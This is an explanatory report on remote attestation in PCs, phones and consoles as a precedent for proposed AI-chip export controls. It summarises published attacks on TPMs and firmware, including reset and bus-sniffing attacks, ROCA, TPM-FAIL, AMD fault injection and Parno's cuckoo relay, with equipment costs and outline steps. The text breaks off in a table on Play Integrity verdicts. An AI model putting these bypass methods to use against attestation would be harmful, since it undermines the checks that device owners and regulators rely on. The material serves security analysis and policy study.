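# Remote attestation in phones, game consoles and anti-cheat software as a precedent for governing AI chips

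## What remote attestation does and why AI chip proposals cite consumer devices

In remote attestation, a device sends a distant verifier a signed statement about the device's identity and the software it runs. The verifier checks the statement and decides, for example, whether a laptop may join a company's network, a player may enter a match, or a server may receive customers' data. A related technique, secure boot, makes a device start only code that an approved party has signed. Very large numbers of PCs, phones and game consoles use one or both techniques, and their owners often want to defeat them to install software of their own choice, copy games or cheat.

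AI policy researchers propose building the same techniques into AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models in data centres. A government could then enforce export controls, or check compliance with a treaty, partly through the hardware. The proposals cite devices that people already own as evidence that this is practical.

### The argument from precedent

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report proposes a security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware is current and, where the rules require one, it has a valid operating licence, a renewable cryptographic permission issued by the manufacturer or a regulator. Other hardware features would let a chip's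 user prove facts about a training run, such as how much computation it used, without revealing sensitive data.

They argue that much of the functionality for this is "already widely deployed", and give three examples. The iPhone blocks unauthorised applications. Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. To prevent cheating, many multiplayer games use the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or firmware component in PCs that stores and signs records of the software a machine has started.

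The same summary cautions that commercial versions are "not typically designed to defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access". It therefore calls for hardening, which it estimates would take leading firms 18 months to four years. The examples easily establish that the functions exist, but a list of deployments cannot settle whether they still work when the attacker is the person in possession of the chip.

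In December 2024, CNAS published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a primer for policymakers by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri. As an example of what the proposals are meant to address, it describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The primer repeats the three examples almost word for word, calls the Secure Enclave (a security subsystem in Apple's chips) "highly reliable", and again says that existing technology needs significant hardening. Its endnotes support the examples with Apple's own security guide, Google's own description of its system, and a 2021 Ars Technica article about a single games company, Riot Games. These sources are good evidence of what the companies built, but they reveal little about how often people got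 past it.

The January report addressed that question in a section on the track record of similar technology. Chris Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, thought the section's examples were good and noted that they include a counter-example, the Secure Enclave, which has largely held up. He was less impressed by the comparison itself, for reasons to do with the attacker's motives. He added that the scheme closely resembles digital rights management, the technology publishers use to control copies of films and games.

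Other proposals use existing hardware mainly because it can be deployed quickly. An earlier design for a firmware off-switch used the security hardware already on chips for this reason. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) follows it with what the paper calls a significantly more secure design, which puts thousands of independent security blocks in each chip. The proposal implies that existing security hardware leaves a gap. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise points out that some hardware-based mechanisms assume nobody has tampered with the hardware, and it calls for more research before anyone relies on anti-tamper measures on AI chips.

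The argument that AI chips can support remote attestation has grown stronger. When *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) urged industry and academia to develop security features for AI accelerators, secure enclaves existed only on general-purpose hardware. Nvidia has since added attestation to its data-centre chips. The engineering questions have had less attention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) criticises policy papers for invoking attestation and kill switches without assessing whether anyone can build them, what they would cost, or which attackers they would need to resist.

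### Hashes, keys and certificates

Attestation combines three standard cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function takes an input of any length, even a whole operating system, and returns a string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, while changing one character gives a completely different one. For a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same hash as the first. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of code or settings that the device records before the code runs.

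A digital signature relies on a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key *sk* secret, while anyone may know the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the holder computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can check the signature by computing Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and *m* has not changed. Deriving *sk* from *pk* would take an impractical amount of computation. A valid signature therefore proves that something with the private key signed the message, but not that the key is still inside the device it was made for.

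A verifier that deals with millions of devices also needs to identify which public keys belong to real ones. It does this using certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The manufacturer's root key might sign a certificate for a product line, whose key signs a certificate for each device. The verifier then stores only the root public key and checks each certificate in the chain.

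### One exchange, step by step

With these tools an attestation takes five steps.

1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, an unpredictable number that cryptographers call a nonce.
2. The device gathers its measurements. It has usually taken them during start-up, in sequence: the first code hashes the bootloader before running it, the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, and so on upwards.
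3. The device signs the nonce and the measurements together, using its attestation key, a private key that should never leave the hardware. In symbols, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *nonce* ‖ *measurements*), where ‖ means that the two strings are joined end to end.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate chain to a manufacturer it trusts, and looks for a revocation, a declaration that the key or device is no longer trustworthy.
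5. The verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects, applies its policy and decides what the device may do.

The nonce stops a device from replaying an old statement from a time when it still ran approved software, but it shows only that the signature is recent. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's common vocabulary for such systems. It warns that a device may have generated the values long before it signs them. A program that takes over the machine after start-up may leave the start-up measurements unchanged. The document also separates the party that appraises the evidence, such as a phone's manufacturer, from the party that acts on the result, such as a bank, though often one organisation does both.

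Every chain of measurements starts with hardware and code that nothing else measures. Engineers call this the root of trust, and every later check relies on it. If it is flawed, every later measurement may be wrong, and the verifier cannot detect this from the signature.

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes the full exchange in the company's data centres. One machine may contain several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for the network card. The service that assigns work challenges all of them with nonces and checks each signature against a signed policy for that machine, which lists the hardware identities, firmware versions and measurements Google expects. Machines that pass receive short-lived credentials and user data. If a machine fails, it receives no customer work and an automated repair system tries to reinstall its software.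 Google says most failures come from bugs in software rollouts rather than from attacks.

### Where attestation differs from secure boot

In secure boot, the device decides on its own whether to run a piece of software. It holds a public key, or a hash of one, that its maker fixed at the factory. The first code to run checks the signature on the next piece of software and stops if the signature is missing or invalid. Apple describes a start-up sequence of this type. It begins in the Boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, which is set when the chip is made and can't be changed afterwards. The sequence loads only operating system software that Apple trusts.

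The precedents in the CNAS reports mix the two techniques, and so do the mechanisms that the proposals would add to AI chips.

| Example or proposal | What makes the decision | What follows from a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone's block on unauthorised software | The phone, using Apple's signatures | The software does not run |
| Google's data-centre checks | A distant service | The machine gets no work or user data |
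| Anti-cheat software that requires a TPM and secure boot | Both the PC and the game company | The player cannot join the game |
| Operating licence for an AI chip | The chip, using a signed licence | The chip stops or slows down |
| Location verification, a rough check of where a chip is | A distant server, from the delay of a signed reply | The authorities learn of a possible diversion |

The iPhone is a closer precedent for an operating licence than for location verification. The CNAS primer credits the Secure Enclave with ensuring that only legitimate operating systems run. But according to Apple, the phone's start-up sequence begins in the main chip's Boot ROM, and the Secure Enclave has a separate Boot ROM, its own encryption engine and protected memory. A good record of guarding keys in the Enclave therefore does not necessarily show that the start-up sequence is secure.

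The difference also determines what happens after a bypass, meaning any method that gets a device what the check should have denied it. With attestation, the verifier can tighten its policy or revoke a key the next day, and the device loses access. This works only while the device needs something the verifier controls, such as a game server or a supply of customer jobs. A smuggled AI chip in a private data centre needs neither. The CNAS proposals therefore pair attestation with a licence that expires, which creates the kind of dependence that game consoles and phones already have for commercial reasons. But the licence check runs on the chip, and an owner who defeats it no longer needs to renew the licence.

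### Four ways the check fails

If an attacker extracts the device's private key, software on any computer can sign false statements that will pass the certificate check. Birkholz and colleagues treat the secrecy of this key as vital and note that, in many uses, even the device's owner must be unable to extract it. Protection ranges from simple separation between programs to special hardware that resists attackers who open the chip or analyse its power use. Keys can also leak at the factory, because a manufacturer that generates them outside the device has to hold them unencrypted somewhere. The usual remedy for a leaked key is to revoke it. This is awkward for a batch key, which many devices share so that it does not identify a single owner, because revoking it shuts out every honest device in the batch.

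Trusted code can also contain a flaw, or an attacker can make sound code misbehave. A measurement identifies code but doesn't show that it is free of errors, so a vulnerable program with the right hash passes. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage, clock or other physical conditions until it skips or corrupts an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. The maker can usually fix a flaw in updatable firmware, but a flaw in the Boot ROM normally stays for the life of the chip.

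In a relay attack, a genuine device running approved software answers the verifier's challenge on behalf of another device. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and the certificate is real. To prevent this, Birkholz and colleagues require a secure association between the evidence and the system it describes, so that a verifier does not accept claims from a different, more trustworthy system. Google's policy lists the exact hardware identity of each root of trust in a machine, which rules out simply substituting another genuine part.

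The last weakness is the verifier, which may accept outdated software, fail to check the revocation list, or admit devices that offer only a weaker form of evidence. An attacker who can change the verifier's policy does not need to tamper with the device. Companies also face commercial pressure to relax the policy. If most failed checks come from faulty updates, as at Google, a strict policy mainly rejects customers' machines that nobody has tampered with.

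These failures differ greatly in how much work it takes to break a second device after the first. Rohlf contrasts a single memory error present in every chip, which makes the attack easy to repeat, with a design that forces the attacker to extract a unique key from each chip using custom hardware. Security engineers call the first kind a class break, meaning that once somebody finds it, it works on many devices with little extra effort. For export control, this difference may matter more than whether a bypass exists, because a smuggler gains very little from one working chip but can build a training cluster with 10,000.

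### What makes a precedent informative

A consumer device is most useful as a precedent for AI chips where the mechanism, the attacker, the stakes and the chance of repair are similar. Google's system is a good match on mechanism, since it attests the same class of data-centre hardware, but a poor match on the attacker, because Google owns the machines and relies on the physical security of its buildings to help protect them. Birkholz and colleagues note that an organisation may trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same device in someone else's hands, because possession makes a number of attacks possible.

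Game consoles are a closer precedent for AI chips here. The expert interviewed in Help Net Security's *Inside console security* said that console makers design mainly to lock the system against its user and are less concerned with attacks on the user's data. An importer of restricted AI chips is in the same position as a console owner who wants to run copied games, since both have physical access to the hardware and can work on it unobserved for as long as they like.

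Rohlf argues that the harm from an iPhone jailbreak, a bypass that lets the owner install unapproved software, is not comparable to the harm from defeating an export control, and that any adversary trying to defeat an export control will invest far more. If hobbyists defeated a mechanism with modest equipment, a state could presumably defeat a similar one, but a mechanism's survival against hobbyists is much weaker evidence that it would withstand a state. However, a maker of expensive data-centre processors can spend more on protection than a console maker, so a failure in a cheap device need not recur in a better-protected chip.

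Repair is the hardest of the four to compare. A console maker can send an update and bar modified machines from its online service, but Rohlf expects patching to be less straightforward when an adversary has the chip. CNAS proposes that a chip must have up-to-date firmware to hold a current licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that AI accelerators last around three years, or that a new generation replaces them about every two, so each new design could fix the previous one's flaws and force attackers to start again. This would help only with chips not yet sold, and a flaw in the permanent code of a chip already in use would remain until the chip is no longer worth running.

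## TPM attestation on personal computers

On a PC, remote attestation usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Many companies build TPMs to a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. TPMs come in two forms. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard that communicates with the main processor over a bus whose wiring is exposed. A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected area inside the processor. Windows 11 requires a TPM 2.0. Many consumer laptops offer only the firmware kind, according to *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023).

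The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) allows a PC to enter any state, including an insecure one, but requires it to report that state accurately, so a TPM does not block software.

### Endorsement keys and attestation keys

Each TPM holds a secret random seed, from which it derives its endorsement key. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the public half of this key belongs to a genuine TPM. The key is effectively unique to the chip, so companies that saw it in every attestation could link the owner's activity on the machine. The TPM therefore creates separate attestation keys and signs with those instead of the endorsement key, and an owner can use a different one for each service.

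A TPM uses its attestation keys to sign only hashes that it has computed itself. Reports about the TPM's own state begin with a fixed header, and the TPM will not sign outside data that begins with the same header. Without this rule, a PC's owner could write a false report in the right format and get a genuine chip to sign it.

A new attestation key has no certificate, so a remote verifier cannot distinguish it from a key generated in ordinary software. An attestation certificate authority (a "privacy authority" in older texts) links the attestation key to the endorsement key in four steps.

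1. The PC sends the authority its endorsement certificate and the public half of the new attestation key.
2. The authority checks the certificate, picks a random secret and encrypts it so that only the holder of the private endorsement key can recover it. It also ties the encrypted message to a hash that identifies the attestation key.
3. The TPM decrypts the message, but releases the secret only if it also holds the attestation key with that hash.
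4. The PC returns the secret to the authority, which now knows that both keys are in the same TPM and issues a certificate for the attestation key.

Verifiers then see a certificate for a key in some genuine TPM, without learning which TPM it is. This privacy makes revocation harder, because a verifier can reject one attestation key but the owner can create another and apply for a new certificate. To impose a lasting ban, the verifier needs either the TPM's endorsement key or help from the authority that issues the certificates.

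The endorsement certificate covers only the TPM. A PC maker can add a platform certificate to vouch that a particular TPM is physically attached to a particular machine.

### How a register records a start-up

A TPM has little memory, so it does not store each measurement separately. It combines them in platform configuration registers, each of which holds a single hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record start-up. It can only extend them:

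new register value = H(old register value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ again means joining two strings end to end. A PC uses this rule during start-up. Each piece of code measures the next piece and extends a register with that measurement before running it (Osborn and Challener, 2013).

Suppose a PC starts in three steps, with measurements *m*₁ for the firmware, *m*₂ for the boot loader and *m*₃ for the core of the operating system, the kernel. The register starts at *r*₀, which is all zeros, and then takes these values:

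*r*₁ = H(*r*₀ ‖ *m*₁)

*r*₂ = H(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₂)

*r*₃ = H(*r*₂ ‖ *m*₃)

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 3, adds the new measurement and keeps the last two digits. The measurements are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the boot loader and 30 for the kernel. If the boot loader is altered, its measurement becomes 46.

| Register after | Approved start-up | Altered boot loader | Kernel measured before boot loader |
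|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First measurement | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second measurement | 36 + 45 = 81 | 36 + 46 = 82 | 36 + 30 = 66 |
| Third measurement | 243 + 30 = 273, so 73 | 246 + 30 = 276, so 76 | 198 + 45 = 243, so 43 |

The kernel is the same in the first two start-ups, but the final values differ because every later calculation builds on a number that the altered boot loader changed. The last column shows the three approved measurements in a different order. Order matters for security because code that runs early can interfere with whatever loads after it. For example, a monitoring program that starts before a driver can watch it load, but a driver that starts first may disable the monitor.

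An altered boot loader can record false measurements for everything it loads, but the firmware has already recorded the boot loader's own measurement before running it. To hide the change, the boot loader would have to find a further measurement that brings the register back to the approved value. This is easy in the toy version, because recording 27 instead of 30 gives the approved value of 73. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to do it.

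The only other way to return a register to an earlier value is to reset it to its starting value, which should happen only when the whole PC restarts. Proposals for new uses of the TPM tend to assume that this holds. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which would replace kernel anti-cheat on Linux with TPM attestation, relies on the one-way rule to prevent anyone from rolling a register back.

### The quote and the event log

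The TPM's signed statement about its registers is called a quote. The verifier chooses which registers it wants to know about and supplies a nonce. The TPM joins the chosen register values, hashes them into one digest *D*, and signs:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *header* ‖ *nonce* ‖ *selection* ‖ *D*)

where *sk* is the private attestation key and *selection* lists the registers. Older TPMs returned the register values along with the signature. TPM 2.0 supports several hash functions at once, so the values might not fit in one reply, and the quote contains only the digest. The PC has to send the values separately, and they may change between the two operations. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that the PC check the digest against the registers before replying, and ask for a new quote if they don't match.

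A verifier cannot work backwards from the hashes in the registers to the software they represent, so the PC keeps an event log, an ordinary file that lists each measurement in order. The verifier repeats the extend calculation for every entry and checks that the results match the signed digest. The log needs no protection of its own, because editing, removing or reordering an entry would cause a mismatch.

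The verifier otherwise makes the same checks as in any remote attestation, but it must also confirm that the attestation key belongs to the same TPM as the endorsement certificate, as in *Peacock* (2026), a design for monitoring PC firmware. Even specialist software can mishandle the basic checks. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness in how an open-source project for building verifiers handles the nonce.

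### Why good values are hard to list

A valid quote shows the verifier which measurements the PC recorded. To judge them, the verifier needs reference values, which are hashes of the firmware, boot loaders and settings it will accept. Preferably, it also has hashes of those with known flaws.

Suppose one PC model has 20 firmware versions in use, 10 common combinations of settings and 15 boot loaders. If all three go into the same register, that register can have 3,000 legitimate final values. With the event log, the verifier can instead check each entry against a list of 45. But the list covers only one model and changes whenever a supplier issues an update. The Trusted Computing Group says that PC makers often cannot know who signed all the code on their machines, because it comes from so many companies. Google avoids most of this difficulty in its data centres because it decides which firmware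 its machines run.

A PC can instead record who signed the code. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) describes an example in BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. By default, BitLocker relies partly on a register that reflects the PC's secure boot configuration, including the certificate that approved the boot loader. Replacing the boot loader with another approved by the same certificate doesn't change that record. Routine updates therefore cause less trouble, but a verifier needs the boot loader's individual hash as well to reject an old version with a known flaw. For this reason, the Trusted Computing Group recommends recording both signers and hashes where revocation matters.

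Reference values are also only as reliable as the firmware that takes the measurements. *Problems with the Static Root of Trust for Measurement*, by Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues, examined a Dell business laptop and found that its firmware did not measure everything it was required to. If firmware does not measure part of itself, an attacker can change that part without changing the register, and the quote will still match the reference values.

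### Resetting and wiretapping separate chips

Most published attacks on TPMs target disk encryption. BitLocker can have the TPM seal the disk key, so that the TPM releases it only when certain registers hold approved values. The TPM checks these values itself, so no remote verifier has to check a quote. But sealing and attestation depend on the same registers and protected memory, so an attack on one often works against the other.

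In the reset attack, someone with access to the motherboard of a PC with a discrete TPM can reset the chip while the rest of the PC keeps running. This returns the TPM's registers to their starting values. The attacker's software then sends the TPM the measurements of an approved start-up, and the registers end at the approved values even though the approved software never ran.

Bernhard Kauer found this weakness in 2004, in chips of the TPM 1.1 generation, and warned that it defeats both sealing and remote attestation. His 2007 paper *OSLO* proposed relying instead on a processor feature that starts a fresh chain of measurements while the PC is running, which leaves less code to trust. The reset still works with TPM 2.0. Werling and colleagues tried it on a Lenovo laptop and a desktop PC with an ASRock motherboard, both running Windows 11 with an Infineon TPM. They decrypted both disks with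 less than ten minutes of physical access to each and at most $5 of equipment.

An attacker can also capture the disk key by listening to the wiring between a discrete TPM and the processor. Werling and colleagues price the equipment for this at about $10 to $1,499. Encrypting the traffic stops an attacker who only listens, but it does not stop one who resets the TPM, because that attacker controls the software communicating with it and can set up an encrypted session too. Hiding the event log would make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct the approved measurements, but honest verifiers also need the log.

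Some motherboards may prevent the TPM from being reset on its own by tying its reset to the whole machine's, but the 2025 experiment worked on two quite different designs. Werling and colleagues recommend adding a PIN to protect disk encryption from thieves, but a PIN does not protect a remote verifier from the owner, who knows it. By resetting the TPM, the owner of a vulnerable PC can obtain a quote that has a genuine signature, a fresh nonce and a valid certificate but describes software that is not running. Revocation helps little, because nobody has stolen a key.

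Some attacks on TPMs do not require physical access. Werling and colleagues cite work from 2024 that reset discrete TPMs using software alone. They also cite two attacks from 2018 that forged register values through the PC's power management. One exploited a bug in a particular program, which the researchers patched. The other exploited a flaw in the TPM 2.0 specification itself, which the researchers reported to Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and Asus.

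### Recovering keys without opening the device

In 2017 researchers showed that a widely used cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and the key is safe only while nobody can work out the primes. The library's primes had too much structure, so an attacker who knew the pattern could use an attack called ROCA to recover the private key from the public key without touching the device.

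Nemec (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, estimated that the ROCA flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page, the flaw is found in chips made as early as 2012. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reported that breaking a 1,024-bit key took at most 45 minutes and $76 of rented computing, and breaking a 2,048-bit key took at most 17 days and $40,300. The average time and cost were half those amounts.

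The discoverers withheld the details until a conference to give people time to replace their keys. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange tried to reconstruct the method from the limited announcement (cr.yp.to, 2017). SecurityWeek reported that they succeeded and made the attack on 2,048-bit keys 5 to 25% faster. They also thought that others could have worked out the method from a 2016 paper. The delay therefore protected owners less than it seemed to.

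SC Magazine's *ROCA vulnerability threatens RSA encrypted devices on heels of KRACK scare* (2017) noted that affected products had passed certification despite the flaw, under both the American FIPS 140-2 standard and a high level of the international Common Criteria scheme.

Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates, but these changed only how a device generates future keys, so owners still had to replace the old ones. Estonia, whose national identity cards used the chips, blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). A TPM's attestation key is simple to replace, but a weak endorsement key would be harder to replace because the manufacturer has certified it and the Trusted Computing Group recommends that firmware upgrades preserve it.

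ROCA was only partly a class break, because one discovery exposed every vulnerable key but an attacker still had to pay for the computation to break each 2,048-bit key. A laptop could recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds. This helped attackers choose targets, but it also let verifiers reject all such keys at once, if they were willing to shut out the keys' honest owners too.

Two years later, *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could recover private keys by measuring how long TPMs took to sign. Each signature of the type it studied uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns enough about these numbers can calculate the private key. On the vulnerable TPMs, the signing time depended slightly on the secret number. The attack needed about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes on Intel's firmware TPM, and fewer than 40,000 signatures on a discrete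 STMicroelectronics TPM that also had Common Criteria certification.

In one experiment, Moghimi and colleagues recovered the private key that identified a VPN server by timing 45,000 connection attempts over a network. Intel and STMicroelectronics both released firmware updates, which solve the problem for a company protecting its own server. But a PC owner who wants to extract an attestation key has no reason to install the update, so a verifier would have to reject TPMs with the old firmware.

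### Fault injection against AMD's firmware TPM

A firmware TPM has no exposed wiring to the processor, so an attacker cannot intercept its signals or reset it in the same way. Its security depends on the part of the processor that runs it. On AMD processors, this is the AMD Secure Processor, a small computer inside the chip that starts before the main cores.

The Secure Processor first runs permanent code, which loads AMD's public key from a separate memory chip and compares the key's hash with a fixed value. If the two match, the code uses the key to check all further firmware. Robert Buhren and colleagues had previously shown that a brief, precisely timed drop in voltage could make this comparison accept the wrong key. Jacob and colleagues used the same weakness to run their own code on the Secure Processor and extract a secret unique to each chip. They then used this secret to decrypt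 everything the firmware TPM had stored.

The equipment cost about $195, including $120 for test probes, and needed no soldering. The researchers demonstrated the full attack on a laptop and two desktop configurations with AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. With practice, they could complete it on a new device in two to three hours. They could then read the same machine's secrets again in about 15 minutes, because the chip's secret never changes.

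Decrypting a TPM's memory is worse than capturing a disk key on its way to the processor, because the TPM's rules about when software may use a key then have no effect. An attacker could use an attestation key stored there to sign quotes on any computer, with any register values. A PIN helps only if the software also uses it to encrypt the data. BitLocker does this, but an attacker who could try guesses at full speed would find a four-digit PIN in around half a second. With a discrete TPM, which limits the number of attempts, guessing the PIN would take days.

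AMD could not repair the processors it had already sold. Jacob and colleagues wrote that a remedy would require changes to the chip or its permanent code, so it could arrive no earlier than the next generation of processors. The older Zen 1 and Zen+ generations have a flaw in their permanent code that gives an attacker control without fault injection. AMD removed the flaw from later designs, but every Zen 1 and Zen+ chip still has it. AMD did use an update to fix a programming error that another researcher had found in the firmware TPM itself. Intel had by then added circuits to detect fault injection in the part of its chips that runs its firmware TPM.

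Christian Werling worked on both the AMD attack and the later reset experiment. In 2023, he and his colleagues preferred discrete TPMs for keys that must never leave the chip, since nobody had publicly extracted the full contents of one. But by 2025, he and his co-authors considered TPMs inside the processor superior because discrete ones are so cheap to reset. Neither kind is sound for attestation against a capable owner, because a vulnerable discrete TPM may sign a false history even if its key stays secret, and the owner can extract the key from the affected AMD processors.

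### Parno's cuckoo attack

These attacks all defeat some part of a TPM, but a relay attack can succeed even when the TPM that responds works exactly as its maker intended. Parno (2008) gave the general argument in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* and named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

Parno imagines a user, Alice, who wants to know whether her PC is safe before she types in a password. She is confident that nobody has opened the case, but the PC may contain malware. She has a small trusted device that can send a challenge and check the reply. An attacker elsewhere has a second PC with its own genuine TPM.

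Alice's device sends a nonce to her PC. Malware on the PC forwards it to the attacker's PC, which has started only approved software. The TPM there signs an accurate quote, and the malware passes it back with that TPM's endorsement certificate. Every check succeeds, so Alice types her password, and the malware copies it. Encrypting the password to the TPM's key would not help, because the TPM belongs to the attacker.

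The endorsement certificate proves that the key belongs to some genuine TPM. It does not show which computer that TPM is in. Parno sets this out in formal logic, and his six axioms reduce to four rules:

1. If someone Alice trusts vouches that a computer is physically secure, it is.
2. A TPM is trustworthy if the computer it is in is physically secure, and untrustworthy if it isn't.
3. A computer is trustworthy if its TPM is, and untrustworthy if its TPM isn't.
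4. If a computer reports that a particular TPM is installed in it, the TPM is installed there.

Alice's PC is C, the attacker's PC is M and the attacker's TPM is T. Alice trusts herself and vouches for C, so C is physically secure by rule 1. The malware makes C report that T is installed there, so T is in C by rule 4. Since C is physically secure, T is trustworthy by rule 2, and C is therefore trustworthy by rule 3. But T is really in M, which is not physically secure, so T is untrustworthy by rule 2. Since T is also in C by rule 4, C is untrustworthy by rule 3. The rules contradict each other, so Alice has no sound basis for a decision.

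Parno shows that disconnecting the PC from the network does not solve the problem, because the contradiction does not depend on a network. An attacker who possesses a TPM may be able to extract its private key and give it to the malware in advance, together with the certificate and a list of approved register values. The malware can then imitate the TPM locally. Parno was making a general point about a chip built to resist only software attacks. The AMD experiment later established the cost of such an attack for one family of processors.

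Setting a deadline for the PC's answer has the same problem, and the TPMs of the time were also far too slow for it. They took half a second or more to identify themselves, long enough for a signal to travel round the world several times. Removing the malware first would prevent the relay, but Alice wanted the attestation so she could find out whether there was any malware.

Parno proposes replacing the remaining rule, rule 4, with better evidence of where the TPM is. A dedicated socket could connect Alice's device directly to the TPM, but PC makers would have to agree on it and add it. Existing ports such as USB were not designed to give a reliable direct connection. The manufacturer could instead print a hash of the TPM's public key on the case, as a barcode that Alice scans with a phone. The phone would then have to be trustworthy too, and on a public terminal someone could stick a different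 barcode over the original. Parno found none of the options available on existing hardware fully satisfactory and left the problem open.

A platform certificate supplies part of the missing evidence, because in it the PC maker vouches that a particular TPM belongs to a particular machine. This helps if the verifier expects a specific machine. But if the verifier accepts any approved PC, the attacker can relay an approved PC's certificate along with its quote.

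Someone checking their own computer wants a truthful answer, but an owner may want to deceive a remote verifier. The owner can do this without malware by having a second PC that runs approved software answer the verifier's challenges. To rule out this substitution, the verifier has to record the identity of each machine's TPM before the owner can swap it, much as Google does for its own servers. The verifier also relies on the key staying in that TPM and the TPM staying in that machine.

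## Android key attestation and Play Integrity

An Android app can obtain an attestation in two ways. With key attestation, the phone's secure hardware creates a certificate, and the company behind the app checks it. With Play Integrity, Google collects evidence from the phone, evaluates it and returns a short verdict. On recent phones, Google's evidence includes a key attestation.

Android is more orderly than the PC market, where a verifier must deal with many TPM makers and a constantly changing mix of firmware. Phone makers that want to include Google's apps must pass Google's tests, and the certificates in their phones normally lead back to a Google root key. This makes verification much simpler, but it also lets Google decide which operating systems count as approved.

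### The certificate from the phone's hardware

Android stores apps' cryptographic keys in a service called the Keystore. On most phones, the Keystore uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the main processor that runs separately from Android. Some phones also have StrongBox, a security processor designed to withstand physical attacks. Key attestation lets a distant server check that a key is in this hardware. It arrived with Android 7.0, according to *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), and Google made it compulsory from Android 8.0.

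Suppose a customer wants to send £500 through a bank's app, and the bank wants to know what kind of phone the request comes from. If the bank uses key attestation directly, the exchange has five steps.

1. The bank's server sends the app a fresh challenge.
2. The app asks the Keystore to create a new key pair and passes on the challenge.
3. The secure hardware creates the pair and writes a certificate for the public key. The certificate includes the challenge and a description of the phone.
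4. The app sends this certificate to the bank, along with the chain that connects it to Google's root key.
5. The bank's server checks each signature, looks for revoked certificates, compares the challenge with the one it sent and reads the description.

The signature in step 3 is:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *pk* ‖ *challenge* ‖ *description*)

where *sk* is the phone's attestation key and *pk* is the new public key. The app can then use the matching private key to sign later messages, such as payment instructions, and the bank knows that they come from the same hardware.

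The description shows whether the new key is in ordinary software, the TEE or StrongBox. It also gives the phone's boot state, which shows whether the phone runs the maker's own operating system, runs a system signed with a key the owner installed, or has its start-up check turned off. Other fields identify the key that signed the operating system, the date of its last security patch and the app that made the request. According to GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, even an attacker who takes control of the system after start-up cannot easily falsify the patch date.

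A bank checking an Android certificate can simply require the maker's operating system and a recent patch, whereas a verifier using a TPM needs a list of acceptable hashes for each piece of start-up software. The bank learns less about the phone, because the certificate doesn't list the software that ran. The secure hardware also relies on the bootloader to report the boot state, so a flaw in the bootloader can cause the hardware to sign a false description.

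The verifier can easily make mistakes too. Google's official guide, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, warns developers to check the certificate on a separate server, because a compromised phone might approve itself. It also warns that an attacker can add extra certificates to the end of a genuine chain, with a false description in one of them, so the server should trust only the description nearest the root. On phones that launched before Android 7.0, software produces certificates in the same format and signs them with a key from Android's published source code. Anyone can forge these certificates, so a bank that doesn't check the root has no protection.

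### The verdict from Google's servers

Play Integrity does most of this work for the bank. For the same payment, the steps are:

1. The app hashes the payment details, such as the recipient and the amount, and passes the hash to Google Play on the phone.
2. Google Play gathers evidence about the app and the phone and sends it to Google's servers.
3. Google appraises the evidence and returns a signed, encrypted token that contains its verdicts and the hash.
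4. The app forwards the token to the bank's server.
5. The bank compares the hash with the payment request it received, reads the verdicts and decides what to do.

If someone changes the recipient after step 1, the hash no longer matches. Google calls this kind of check a standard request. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, it usually takes a few hundred milliseconds, partly because the phone stores some of the evidence between requests. A classic request uses a nonce from the bank and starts a fresh assessment, which takes a few seconds. Google recommends it for rare and especially valuable actions.

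The bank receives one or more labels, never the phone's certificate. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines these labels. The current rules for phones running Android 13 or later took effect in May 2025.

| Label | What the phone must prove | Google's estimate of the drop in phones with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | It is a physical Android device with key attestation, though its start-up check may be off | About 0.4% |
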